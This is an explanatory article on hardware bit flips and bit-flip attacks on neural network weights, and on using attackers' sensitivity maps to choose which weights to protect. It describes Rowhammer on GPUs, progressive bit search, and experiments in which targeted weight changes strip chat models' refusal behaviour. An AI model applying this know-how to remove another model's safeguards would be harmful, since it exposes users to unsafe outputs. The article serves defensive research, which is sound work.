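# Using attackers' sensitivity maps to protect selected neural network weights

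## What happens when a bit in a stored weight changes?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. A computer stores each weight as a short row of binary digits, or bits. A hardware fault or an attacker can change one of those bits from 0 to 1 or the reverse, which is called a bit flip. Most flips in a large network have no effect that a user would notice, but a few can wreck it, and since at least 2019 researchers have published methods for finding those few. A defender who lacks the resources to protect every weight could use the results to choose which ones to protect.

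Each unit in a layer of a neural network multiplies each of the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the previous layer by a separate weight and adds the products: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The sum, usually after passing through a simple function, becomes an input to the next layer. If a bit flip changes the weight w₁ by an amount d, the sum changes by d × x₁, and the error carries into every later layer. The harm depends partly on the rest of the network and partly on the size of d, which depends on how the computer stores numbers.

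### Integers, floating-point numbers and quantization

The simplest format in common use is the 8-bit integer (INT8). It uses two's complement, in which the lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the top bit is worth −128. The number 37 is 32 + 4 + 1, so it is stored as 00100101. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 36, while flipping the top bit adds −128 and changes it to −91.

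Few weights are whole numbers, so storing them in this format requires rounding. This is a form of quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits each. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that divides the largest absolute weight in a group by 127 to get a step size, then stores each weight as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a stored 37 stands for 0.37. Flipping the lowest bit changes that weight to 0.36, and flipping the top bit instead changes it to −0.91. No single flip can move a weight in this group by more than 128 steps, or 1.28, which is about the size of the group's largest weight.

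Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling. They work like scientific notation. A 32-bit one has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a whole number m, and its value is (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/2²³). Because e is in the exponent, flipping one of its bits multiplies or divides the weight. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one flip changing a weight from 6.293799 to 412468.5. The flip added 16 to the exponent, so the weight grew by a factor of about 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

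The top exponent bit is worth 128, and it is 0 in every number smaller than 2. Nearly all weights are that small. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Chen and colleagues counted only 1,445 larger weights among 124 million. Flipping the bit to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. A weight between 1 and 2 stops being a finite number. For the weight of 0.37, the formats compare as follows.

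| Format | Bit that flips | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | lowest bit | 0.36 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | top bit | −0.91 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest fraction bit | 0.37, changed by about 0.00000003 |
| 32-bit floating point | sign bit | −0.37 |
| 32-bit floating point | top exponent bit | about 1.26 × 10³⁸ |

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) express this difference in formulas. They assume that each stored bit flips independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate. For an integer of B bits, the variance of the resulting error is p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3, in squared steps. With eight bits, the last factor is 21,845, and the top bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters. For floating-point weights, they find that exponent flips cause rare but potentially enormous errors. The independence assumption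 suits isolated faults but fits poorly when a whole memory line fails or errors come in bursts, and they do not offer their figures as predictions for such cases.

Many models use 16-bit floating-point formats as a compromise. Float16 has five exponent bits, so its worst flip multiplies a value by 2¹⁶. Bfloat16 has eight, as 32-bit floats do, so its worst flip multiplies a value by 2¹²⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that bfloat16 was more vulnerable than float16 in tests that put faults in the values a model computes along the way, not in its stored weights. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the float16 version of a model called Phi scored 62.79% when the top exponent bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% when any other bit did.

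Quantization doesn't fully solve the problem, because quantized models usually keep a small share of their numbers at higher precision, where rounding would reduce accuracy too much. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. Flipping a bit in the quantized weights lowered accuracy by a median of 0 percentage points, compared with 75 for a bit in the high-precision numbers. In the image models they tested, the quantized part held up to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so an accidental flip will nearly always hit a bit that has little effect, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can target the high-precision numbers.

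### Where bit flips come from

High-energy particles from cosmic radiation can flip a bit when they strike a chip. Radiation is a practical concern outside AI too. Airbus (2025) asked operators of A320-family aircraft to take immediate precautionary action after finding that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls. Transistors also wear with age, which slows them until they make computing errors (*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, 2026). *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on training language models through hardware failures, lists radiation, shrinking transistors, and the low operating voltages that designers choose to save power as causes.

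Finally, an attacker can flip bits on purpose. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which activity in one part of a memory chip disturbs neighbouring cells. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it to flip bits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. One flip cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

Accidental and malicious bit flips leave the same kind of trace in memory, so a defence that repairs weights need not distinguish between them. Either can crash the machine, but a crash is easier to notice than a machine that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Engineers call this second kind of failure silent data corruption.

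### What an attacker knows and can write

A bit error rate is a reasonable way to describe accidental errors because they occur at random. To describe an attacker, we have to state what they know about the model and which bits they can change.

Most published attacks assume "white-box" knowledge, meaning that the attacker has the architecture (the plan of the layers), the exact value of every weight and some test data, and can run the model to measure how its errors respond to each weight. *TFL* (2026), which describes an attack that makes a language model give chosen false answers to chosen prompts, assumes the attacker has all of this but not the original training data. The white-box assumption is reasonable for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the attacker can study a copy at leisure and needs access to the victim's machine only at the end.

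Companies often train a downloaded model further before they deploy it, so the attacker's copy no longer matches. Abumandour and colleagues point out that this makes a planned series of flips outdated. But further training doesn't reliably hide the weights that matter, because Wang and colleagues found that single flips often carry over. They picked bits on three public language models and flipped the corresponding bits in nine models that other developers had built on them to handle images as well as text. In this "grey-box" setting, the attacker knows the underlying public model but not the present weights. In the models built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 candidates from the most damaging selection method each cut accuracy by at least half. In those built on Gemma-2-2B, no method's 64 candidates included more than six such bits.

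Some attackers need even less information or access. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) consider an attacker who can read and write the weights but has no data and cannot run the model. Abumandour and colleagues brought all ten models they tested close to random guessing without knowing any weight values.

Attackers also differ in how many bits they can change, and which ones. *TFL* works with fewer than 50 flips, and Wang and colleagues allow exactly one per attack. Only some memory cells flip under disturbance, so an attack that depends on particular bits fails if those bits are stored in cells that don't flip. Malicious software with full control of the machine doesn't have this limitation. A defence that withstands a few flips caused by memory disturbance may therefore be useless against an intruder who can rewrite the model file.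 Attackers may or may not know about the defence. One who knows about it and plans around it is called an adaptive attacker, and a fair test of any published defence has to include one.

### Loss of ability and loss of safety behaviour

Most bit-flip research measures damage to general ability, usually through accuracy on a set of questions and, for language models, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Both measures can miss some damage. Wang and colleagues found that flipping any one of at least 14 bits, out of 64 candidates, made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half of a multiple-choice test while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

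A flip or a set of changes could also weaken only safety behaviour, such as a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, without affecting general ability. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) looked for weights that matter more to refusal than to ordinary usefulness, and altered 0.19% of the weights in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The model then replied to 53 of 100 harmful test requests without the usual refusal phrases. Its accuracy on a small general benchmark fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%, so an operator who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

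This experiment did not demonstrate a bit-flip attack. Karamat and Chamon changed the weights in software, and 0.19% of a model that size is about 13 million weights, far more than anyone could expect to reach through memory faults. Counting refusal phrases is also a rough measure, since a reply can lack them and still be useless to the person asking. Still, the experiment gives defenders reason to treat damage to accuracy and damage to refusal separately, because a list of the weights that matter most for accuracy may not include those that matter most for refusal.

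### Error-correcting codes

The standard remedy for flipped bits is an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds extra bits, computed from the data, so that a limited number of errors can be found and repaired. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects one wrong copy of each bit but triples the memory.

Richard Hamming's code of 1950 does the same job with fewer bits. It adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit belongs to a group and is set so that the count of 1s in that group is even. The groups overlap so that each of the seven bits belongs to a different combination of them. When one bit flips, the count becomes odd in exactly the groups that contain it, so the decoder can identify the bit and flip it back. The three counts can be odd or even in eight combinations, just enough to distinguish an error in each of the seven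 positions from one another and from no error. The seven bits form a codeword, the block that the decoder corrects as one unit.

This code can repair only one error per codeword. If two bits flip, the odd groups point to a third, correct bit, and the decoder flips that one too. One more check bit lets the decoder detect a double error but not repair it, and three errors can still cause a wrong repair. If faults are random and independent and one bit in 1,000 is wrong, a seven-bit codeword contains an error about once in 143 cases and two or more errors about once in 48,000, so the code repairs nearly all the affected codewords. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who can aim two flips at one codeword. Even without such aim, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports producing 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within single 16-byte blocks on four GPUs. The paper assumes that the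 GPUs' built-in code repairs one error per block.

A code's memory overhead depends on the length of the codeword. Three check bits for four data bits add 75% to the memory. Seven check bits are enough for 64 data bits and add 11%, but the code can then correct only one flipped bit in the whole codeword.

### Using the map for defence

Strongly protecting every weight in a model with billions of them takes many check bits, so a defender would rather put those bits where flips do harm. This only makes sense if some flips do much more harm than others.

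There is strong evidence that some sign bits matter much more than others. Galil and colleagues flipped sign bits at random in 48 image classifiers and found that for many of them even 100,000 flips did not consistently lower accuracy. They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion weights, on 50 mathematics problems. It solved 78% of them when intact, 70% after 27 random sign flips, and none after two chosen sign flips. However, flipping the top exponent bit of a single random weight reduced the same model's score to 6%. A defender of floating-point weights may therefore have to protect the top exponent bit in a great many weights, as well as every bit in a few weights.

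Bit flips have uneven effects in integer weights too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model stored in 8-bit integers, each with random flips at a rate of 3 bits in 10,000. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers then identified single bits that could reproduce a collapse when flipped. Random faults sometimes hit such bits, so knowing where they are would help even a defender who expects no attack.

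Attackers find these weights by giving each weight, bit or layer a sensitivity score, which estimates how much the model's behaviour would change if that item changed. The resulting ranking is called a sensitivity map. Galil and colleagues propose that defenders also use the map and protect only the top-ranked weights, an approach called selective protection.

The proposal depends on the sensitivity map, and different methods produce different maps. Wang and colleagues took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five published methods and flipped them one at a time. On Llama-2-7B, 61 of the bits from one method raised perplexity above 1,000, and none of the bits from another did. On Gemma-2-2B, the first method found no harmful bits, while progressive bit search, a widely used attack from 2019, found three that each raised perplexity above 1,000. A defender who protected only the first method's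 64 bits in Gemma would have left all three exposed.

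## How do people find the weights that matter most?

The most direct way to measure how much a weight matters is to change it, run the model on some test questions and count how many more it gets wrong. Doing this for every weight in a model with billions of them would take billions of test runs, so most published scores are estimates that take less computation. Many of these scores come from pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller and faster. Pruning requires finding the weights that matter least, and a defender can use the same ranking to find the ones that matter most.

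### Magnitude and curvature

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, meaning its size without its sign. Computing it requires no data or test runs. Magnitude is a reasonable guess at which weights matter most, because deleting a large weight or flipping its sign changes the network's sums more than doing the same to a small one.

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed a better estimate. They started from the loss L, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are on a set of examples. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount dᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

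ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢdᵢ² + (terms for pairs of weights)

Here gᵢ is the gradient, the slope of the loss as weight i changes, and hᵢ is the curvature, which is how fast that slope changes. A weight with high curvature is at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, where a small change in the weight in either direction raises the loss sharply.

In 1989, a network of 2,600 weights already had about 6.5 million second-derivative terms, so Le Cun and colleagues dropped the ones for pairs of weights. They also assumed that training had brought the loss to a minimum, where its slope is zero, and ignored all terms beyond the second order. For a single weight, this leaves ΔL ≈ ½hd². Deleting a weight means changing it by −w, so its score is ½hw².

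Galil and colleagues apply the same formula to sign flips. A sign flip changes a weight by −2w, so the predicted harm is 2hw². This is four times the predicted harm of deletion for every weight, so the ranking stays the same. This ranking can differ from a ranking by magnitude, as the following example shows.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Curvature | 0.2 | 2.0 |
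| Predicted harm from deletion (½hw²) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Predicted harm from a sign flip (2hw²) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Suppose weight A is twice as large as weight B, but the loss is ten times as sensitive to a change of a given size in B. Ranking by magnitude puts A first, while ranking by curvature puts B first. A defender who can protect only one weight and chooses it by magnitude would protect the wrong one.

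Le Cun and colleagues tested their score on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights first raised the error much less than deleting those smallest in magnitude first. Deleting weights at random raised the error too much to plot on the same scale. Their predictions matched the real error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that, the real error was higher than predicted because the terms they had left out began to matter. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), objected to the omission of the pair terms and warned that pruning by magnitude often removes the wrong weights, since small ones can be necessary for low error.

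The formula is an approximation for small changes. Flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, which is far too large a change for the formula to handle. Scores of this kind can therefore help a defender decide which sign bits to protect, but they are unreliable for exponent bits.

### Scores that are cheaper to compute

Another approach keeps the gradient term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped. Deleting a weight changes the loss by about −gw, so the score is the size of the gradient times the weight. But the average gradient is close to zero after training. If one example gives a slope of +3 and another gives −3, they cancel, although the weight clearly matters to both. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, SNIP, which avoids this by ignoring the sign for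 each example before averaging, so the two examples give an average of 3.

The squared gradient can also approximate the curvature. Galil and colleagues use it because the standard procedure for computing gradients covers all of a network's weights at once. The approximation is rough, and they add the weight's magnitude to the score so that it does not depend entirely on gradients.

Activation-weighted magnitude, which Qi and colleagues discuss under the name Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. A weight of 1.0 with a typical input of 0.1 scores 0.1, and a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 2 scores 1. This method needs some example data but no gradients. It is closely related to the 1989 score, ½hw², where h is the curvature for the weight w. Le Cun and colleagues showed that h = cx², where x is the weight's input and c is the curvature for the sum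 that the weight contributes to. Their score is therefore ½c(wx)². If c were the same everywhere, ranking by |w| × |x| would give the same order.

A defender can also measure the sensitivity of whole layers directly. They inject faults into one layer of their own copy of the model, measure how much accuracy drops, restore the layer and move on to the next. This is practical because a model has far fewer layers than weights, and it works even when the changes to the weights are large.

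Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of the five largest weights in ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, and the network lost 0.39% of its accuracy. When they instead flipped five large weights from one group of layers, it lost 99.8%. The largest weights in this network happened to be in layers where flipping them did little harm, so measuring the harm layer by layer would have corrected the mistake of choosing weights by magnitude alone.

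Layer measurements can miss a rare dangerous weight because random faults will seldom hit it. Suppose one weight in a layer of 10 million can wreck the model, and each trial changes 100 weights at random. On average, only one trial in 100,000 will hit that weight, so the layer will almost certainly look safe.

### Scores for safety behaviour

All of these scores depend on what the defender counts as harm. If the examples are general questions and the loss measures wrong answers, the map shows which weights matter for general ability. To map safety behaviour, researchers compute a score on examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

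Many of the weights that score highly on refusals also matter for other tasks, since a model must understand a request before it can refuse it. Contrastive scores try to isolate the weights specific to safety by subtracting each weight's importance for general ability from its importance for safety. Suppose one weight scores 10 for safety and 9 for general ability, while another scores 6 and 1. The first has the higher safety score, but its contrastive score is only 1, while the second's is 5. Some researchers instead take the top-ranked weights for safety and remove any that are also top-ranked for general ability.

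Subtraction is useful for finding weights whose loss an ordinary accuracy test would miss. It is less suitable for deciding what to protect, because it can exclude weights that matter for both safety and general ability, and those still need protection. A defender would do better to combine the two maps.

Qi and colleagues proposed a different safety score in 2026, called Expected Safety Impact (ESI). They define S as the average safety rating of a model's responses to harmful requests, with a second model as the judge. The score of a weight is

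ESI = |σ × (slope of S as the weight changes)|

where σ is a standard deviation that estimates how much the weight is likely to change. Using the gradient alone amounts to assuming that every weight changes by the same amount, and gradient times weight assumes that large weights change more. Qi and colleagues argue that neither is realistic, because weights vary by different amounts in different parts of a model. They chose σ with further training in mind, however. The size of a bit flip depends on the number format and on which bit flips, so σ is not a natural estimate of it.

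To test the score, they added random noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights in several chat models and measured how often the models complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They did the same with 1% of weights chosen in other ways. The table shows the percentage of requests each model fully complied with.

| How they chose the 1% | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
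|---|---|---|---|
| No weights changed | 15.3 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| At random | 15.6 | 16.9 | 3.5 |
| Effect of removing whole neurons | 28.5 | 31.8 | 10.5 |
| Gradient alone | 32.4 | 37.5 | 5.8 |
| Activation-weighted magnitude | 36.8 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| Gradient times weight | 37.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| Expected Safety Impact | 59.1 | 56.3 | 24.2 |

Random noise did almost no damage, so the effect depended on which weights received the noise. ESI also beat the older scores by a wide margin on all three models. The harmful requests used to compute the scores came from a different collection than those in the test, which makes it less likely that the map only fits one set of requests. A reply counted only if another model, GPT-4o, gave it the highest of five ratings for compliance, so nonsense from a broken model would not have raised the figures.

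In two further experiments, Qi and colleagues used the score to choose which weights to update. In the first, they gave safety training to a version of Llama3-8B that had not had any. Updating only the top-ranked 1% of weights reduced its compliance rate from 41.2% to 5.2%, compared with 4.0% when they updated all weights and 32.7% when they updated a random 1%. In the second, they trained a chat model to classify news articles. Updating only the lowest-ranked 10% of weights raised the compliance rate by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for a random 10%. The score therefore seems to be informative at both ends of the ranking.

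Some researchers avoid using formulas for importance. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeSeek* that the usual safety scores are unreliable rules of thumb. They attach an adjustable switch to each part of a model, which can be anything from a single weight to a whole layer, and use training to learn which parts a behaviour depends on. This optimizes for the behaviour directly but requires a separate training run for each behaviour.

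### How concentrated the damage is

In most image models, flipping a small share of the sign bits can do most of the possible damage. Galil and colleagues tested 48 image classifiers. Random sign flips did little to most of them, but ten flips chosen by score cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48.

Some models depend on a few weights much more than others do. Ten flips chosen without running the model removed 99.6% of a ShuffleNetV2 classifier's accuracy but only 22.2% of an EfficientNet-B5 classifier's. Larger models were not consistently safer. Random flips were usually harmless, but 16 networks lost at least half their accuracy when 100,000 randomly chosen weights changed sign.

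The pattern is similar in language models. Nemotron Nano, which has 8 billion weights, solved 94% of 50 mathematics problems when intact. It still solved 92% after 100 random sign flips, but 17 chosen flips in the same part of the model reduced its score to zero. In Qwen3-4B, 100 random flips lowered the score slightly more, from 86% to 80%. Galil and colleagues suggest that small errors can build up in language models because each word a model produces affects the words that follow.

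An even more extreme case is "super weights", individual weights that a language model can't do without. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting previously identified super weights to zero in five models raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A defender who measured harm with that test alone would have underestimated the importance of those weights.

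### Whether different scores agree

Different scores often rank different weights as important. Galil and colleagues compared several pruning scores on the same 48 image models. Some models that withstood flips chosen by magnitude were vulnerable to flips chosen by curvature, and for others the reverse was true. Flips chosen by their combined score did damage most reliably, which suggests that each part of the score identifies some weights that the other misses.

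Choosing weights by magnitude alone can also fail completely. The researchers who confirmed the super weights searched five other models for similar ones by looking for large weights, but deleting the weights they found had no measurable effect. They concluded that super weights depend on unusually large values that each family of models produces as it runs, which a score based only on stored weights can't reflect.

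Ranking methods sometimes disagree only about certain kinds of component. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of language models' attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's information separately. The better methods, which included direct intervention and learned switches, mostly agreed with each other. The weaker gradient-based methods ranked attention heads much as the better methods did but ranked MLP blocks differently. These rankings covered whole components, not single weights, but they are still a reason for a defender to check a quickly computed gradient map against direct measurements before relying on it.

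### Whether a map survives a change of data

A safety map would be of limited use if it changed whenever the defender used a different set of harmful requests. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by making ten maps of the same model, each from a different dataset. They measured agreement by dividing the number of items in all ten maps by the number in at least one, so identical maps would score 1.

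Across four chat models, maps based on gradient times weight scored between 0.28 and 0.46, and maps based on activation-weighted magnitude scored between 0.55 and 0.72. After Li and colleagues removed the weights that also mattered for general ability, the ranges fell to 0.15–0.26 and 0.25–0.37. They could not run the same test on a method for locating safety in a few whole layers, because they could not reproduce its published results.

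They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region, and that one may not exist. The results count against treating any single map as complete, but agreement among ten maps is a strict test. Suppose each map has 100 weights, of which 60 are in every map and 40 are in no other. The score would be the 60 shared weights divided by the 460 distinct weights, or 0.13, even though every map shares most of its weights with the others. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common, so the real maps agree far more than chance would produce. Both of these scores also used only 128 examples per dataset, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. A defender could reduce the problem by using more examples, or by protecting every weight that appears in any of several maps, which would mean protecting more weights.

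Stability also doesn't show that a map is right. Magnitude uses no data, so its map would score a perfect 1 on this test, even though it failed to find super weights. Activation-weighted magnitude may have been more stable than gradient times weight partly because less of its score depends on the examples.

Qi and colleagues also checked the stability of ESI by replacing the judge model. Noise in the top 1% of Llama3-8B's weights raised compliance to 59.1% with one judge and 59.3% with the other. The largest difference across the models tested this way was 2.7 percentage points. This shows that both judges lead to maps that identify weights where noise is harmful, but two maps could have equal effects without containing the same weights.

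### Changes of number format and further training

A map made for one number format may be wrong for another. In floating-point storage, a sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, so large weights are at greater risk. In the 8-bit integer format, flipping a weight's top bit changes it by the same amount for every weight in a group, which is 1.28 if the step is 0.01. Suppose a third weight, C, has a value of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. The predicted harm from a sign flip in C is 0.0002, far less than in A or B. For a flip of the top integer bit, ½hd² gives about 0.16 for A, 1.64 for B and 0.82 for C, which puts C well above A. A change of 1.28 is too large for these predictions to be accurate, but they show why the order can change.

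Even within one number format, the damage from a bit flip depends on which kind of bit is flipped. Galil and colleagues compared ten sign flips with ten flips of the top exponent bit in 11 image models. EfficientNet-B0 lost 95.8% of its accuracy to the sign flips and 37.4% to the exponent flips, while ResNet-18 lost 70.6% to the sign flips and 99.9% to the exponent flips. Galil and colleagues left the effect of exponent-type attacks on quantized models for future work, so it is safest to make a new map after quantization.

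There is less evidence about whether a map stays useful after further training. Wang and colleagues found that harmful bits in Mistral-7B usually stayed harmful in models built on it, which suggests that an old map can keep some of its value. However, they tested 64 bits per method, not a whole ranking. Recalculating most scores takes little compute, so a defender has little reason to depend on a map made before the last round of training.

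### Why a safety map is not a list of dangerous bits

When Qi and colleagues added noise to the top-ranked 0.1% of Llama3-8B's weights, about 8 million of them, compliance with harmful requests rose from 15.3% to 42.4%. Because these weights were all changed together, the result doesn't show whether flipping a few bits among them would have any effect, and changing most of them individually may do no harm. Karamat and Chamon also found that refusal depends disproportionately on a small share of the weights, but they have not yet compared their selection with random or magnitude-based ones.

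Knowing exactly which weights are dangerous matters less to a defender than to an attacker who can flip only a few bits. The defender can protect all 8 million weights on the map. In a 16-bit format, they take up 16 megabytes of a 16-gigabyte model, so storing two extra copies of each would add only 0.2% to the memory. The greater risk for the defender is that a dangerous weight is missing from the map.

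## Does guarding the weights on an attacker's map stop the attack?

Protecting every bit that an attacker plans to flip defeats that plan, but the attacker can then choose other bits. The value of the protection therefore depends on how much harm the unprotected bits can do. Suppose the harm from separate flips adds up, and a model fails after 100 units of harm. If ten bits each do 50 units and every other bit does 0.01, protecting those ten raises the number of flips an attacker needs from 2 to 10,000. If 10,000 bits each do 50 units, an attacker still needs only 2 flips after ten of them are protected.

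Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, and only experiments can show where. The most informative experiments let the attacker search again after the defender has protected the first set of bits.

### Repeating the attacker's search

In *DNN-Defender*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) built their list of protected bits using progressive bit search, the same method they expected attackers to use. They ran the search on a copy of the model until its accuracy was close to random guessing, recorded the flipped bits, restored the copy and searched again with those bits excluded. They repeated this until the list was as long as they wanted. Twenty flips reduced the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from 91.71% to 10.90%, so the first round for that model would add about 20 bits to the list.

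DNN-Defender is meant to stop Rowhammer and similar attacks, which need time to disturb a row of memory cells. It copies each row that contains a listed bit to a new place before any of its bits can flip, so the attacker has to start again. This takes up no extra storage, but the memory can move only a limited number of rows in the time available. Zhou and colleagues estimate between 7,000 and 55,000, depending on how easily bits in the memory flip. All of these figures come from simulated hardware.

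An attacker who doesn't know about the defence fails, because every bit they plan to flip is guarded. Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who keeps searching beyond the guarded bits. They used VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When they guarded 8,000 bits instead of 2,000, this attacker needed about six times as many extra flips. With 24,000 bits guarded, the attack did no more damage than random flips. Guarding more bits also slowed the attack on two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

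The paper gives 24,000 bits as about 4% of the model, which can't be right, because the whole model would then have only 600,000 bits, or 75,000 8-bit weights. The usual version of VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 has about 9.2 million weights, or 74 million bits, so the list covered about 0.03% of the bits. The defence needed a much shorter list, relative to the model's size, than Zhou and colleagues claimed.

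However, the hardware would have to protect more of the model than the number of listed bits suggests, because it moves whole rows. If a row holds 8,192 bytes, a common size, this model fills about 1,130 rows, and 24,000 listed bits would average 21 per row. Unless those bits cluster in a few rows, the hardware would have to keep moving most of the model, and with a model this small it might as well protect everything. Moving a row also protects its unlisted bits, which the test appears to treat as exposed.

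Zhou and colleagues also compared their defence with others on ResNet-20. With their defence, accuracy stayed at 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips, while the same number reduced a rival network with binary weights to 10%. But they had protected exactly as many bits as the attack tried to flip. The result shows, as expected, that blocking the right bits works, but it doesn't show what would happen after one more flip. The test with the adaptive attacker is much better evidence.

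### One method's map against another method's attack

DNN-Defender made its list with the same search that the attack used. A real defender may not know which method an attacker will use, so it matters whether a map made with one method also protects against another.

Galil and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers. They used their own score, which relies on magnitude, to choose which weights to protect, and then attacked with progressive bit search, which relies on gradients. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost, averaged over attacks of one to ten bit flips. The number of protected weights is in brackets.

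| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% of weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87 | 58.83 (100) | 0.00 (100,000) |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87 | 39.08 (250) | 1.30 (250,000) |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30 | 40.51 (900) | 0.21 (900,000) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90 | 99.80 (30) | 44.30 (30,000) |

Protecting only 250 weights in ResNet-50 more than halved the damage, and protecting 1% of the weights almost eliminated it in all of the first three models. Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% nullifies the attack on every model they tried, but by their own figures MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30% of its accuracy.

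MobileNet-V2 is a compact network designed for phones, so 0.001% of its weights is only 30. That small number doesn't fully explain the result, because MobileNet-V2 with 30,000 protected weights still fared slightly worse than ResNet-50 with 250. Perhaps a compact network has fewer redundant weights, so damaging bits continue further down the ranking. Protecting a percentage of weights that works for one model may be far too little for another.

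Galil and colleagues also do not say whether progressive bit search could look for new bits after they had protected some of the weights. If it chose its flips on the unprotected model and the protection then blocked some of them, the table only shows how many of the damaging flips were on the map. If it searched only the unprotected weights, the result is much stronger, because it would mean that the search could not find ten flips in the other 99% of ResNet-18 that did any measurable damage.

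An appendix to the paper describes more protection tests, but they don't show whether protection stops an attacker, because they used random flips and no search. Galil and colleagues took the 16 image classifiers most vulnerable to 100,000 random sign flips and protected between 1% and 20% of the sign bits in each. Protecting randomly chosen bits barely helped even at 20% coverage, as expected, since about 80,000 of the flips would still get through. When they protected the largest weights instead, the damage fell sharply even at modest coverage, although protecting 5% of the weights would block only about 5,000 flips. This is good evidence that a map helps against accidental faults, which don't adapt to a defence.

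### Do different maps contain the same bits?

Very short lists transfer poorly between methods, at least in language models. The main evidence is Wang and colleagues' study of single-bit flips, which compared the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five attack methods. The table shows how many of each method's 64 bits cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half when flipped alone.

| Method that chose the 64 bits | Bits that each cut accuracy by at least half |
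|---|---|
| Magnitude (the method of Galil and colleagues) | 1 |
| Magnitude and gradient (their improved version) | 12 |
| Activation-weighted magnitude | 1 |
| Progressive bit search | 44 |
| AttentionBreaker, an attack that uses evolutionary search | 62 |

These counts limit how much the lists can overlap. The magnitude list contains only one damaging bit, so it missed at least 43 of the 44 damaging bits from progressive bit search. By the same reasoning, the list that combines magnitude and gradient missed at least 32.

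This seems to conflict with the image-classifier results, in which a magnitude map protected well against progressive bit search. The difference in list length may explain much of the conflict. In a model of this size, 64 bits touch at most one weight in 100 million, while 1% coverage would include more than 70 million weights. Two rankings can differ in their top 64 and still share most of their top 1%. The comparison also put the magnitude method at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Galil and colleagues designed it mainly for flipping several sign bits together in floating-point weights, not single bits in 8-bit integers.

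A defender who wants a short list could combine those from several methods, which at 64 bits each would cost almost nothing.

### Tests on language models

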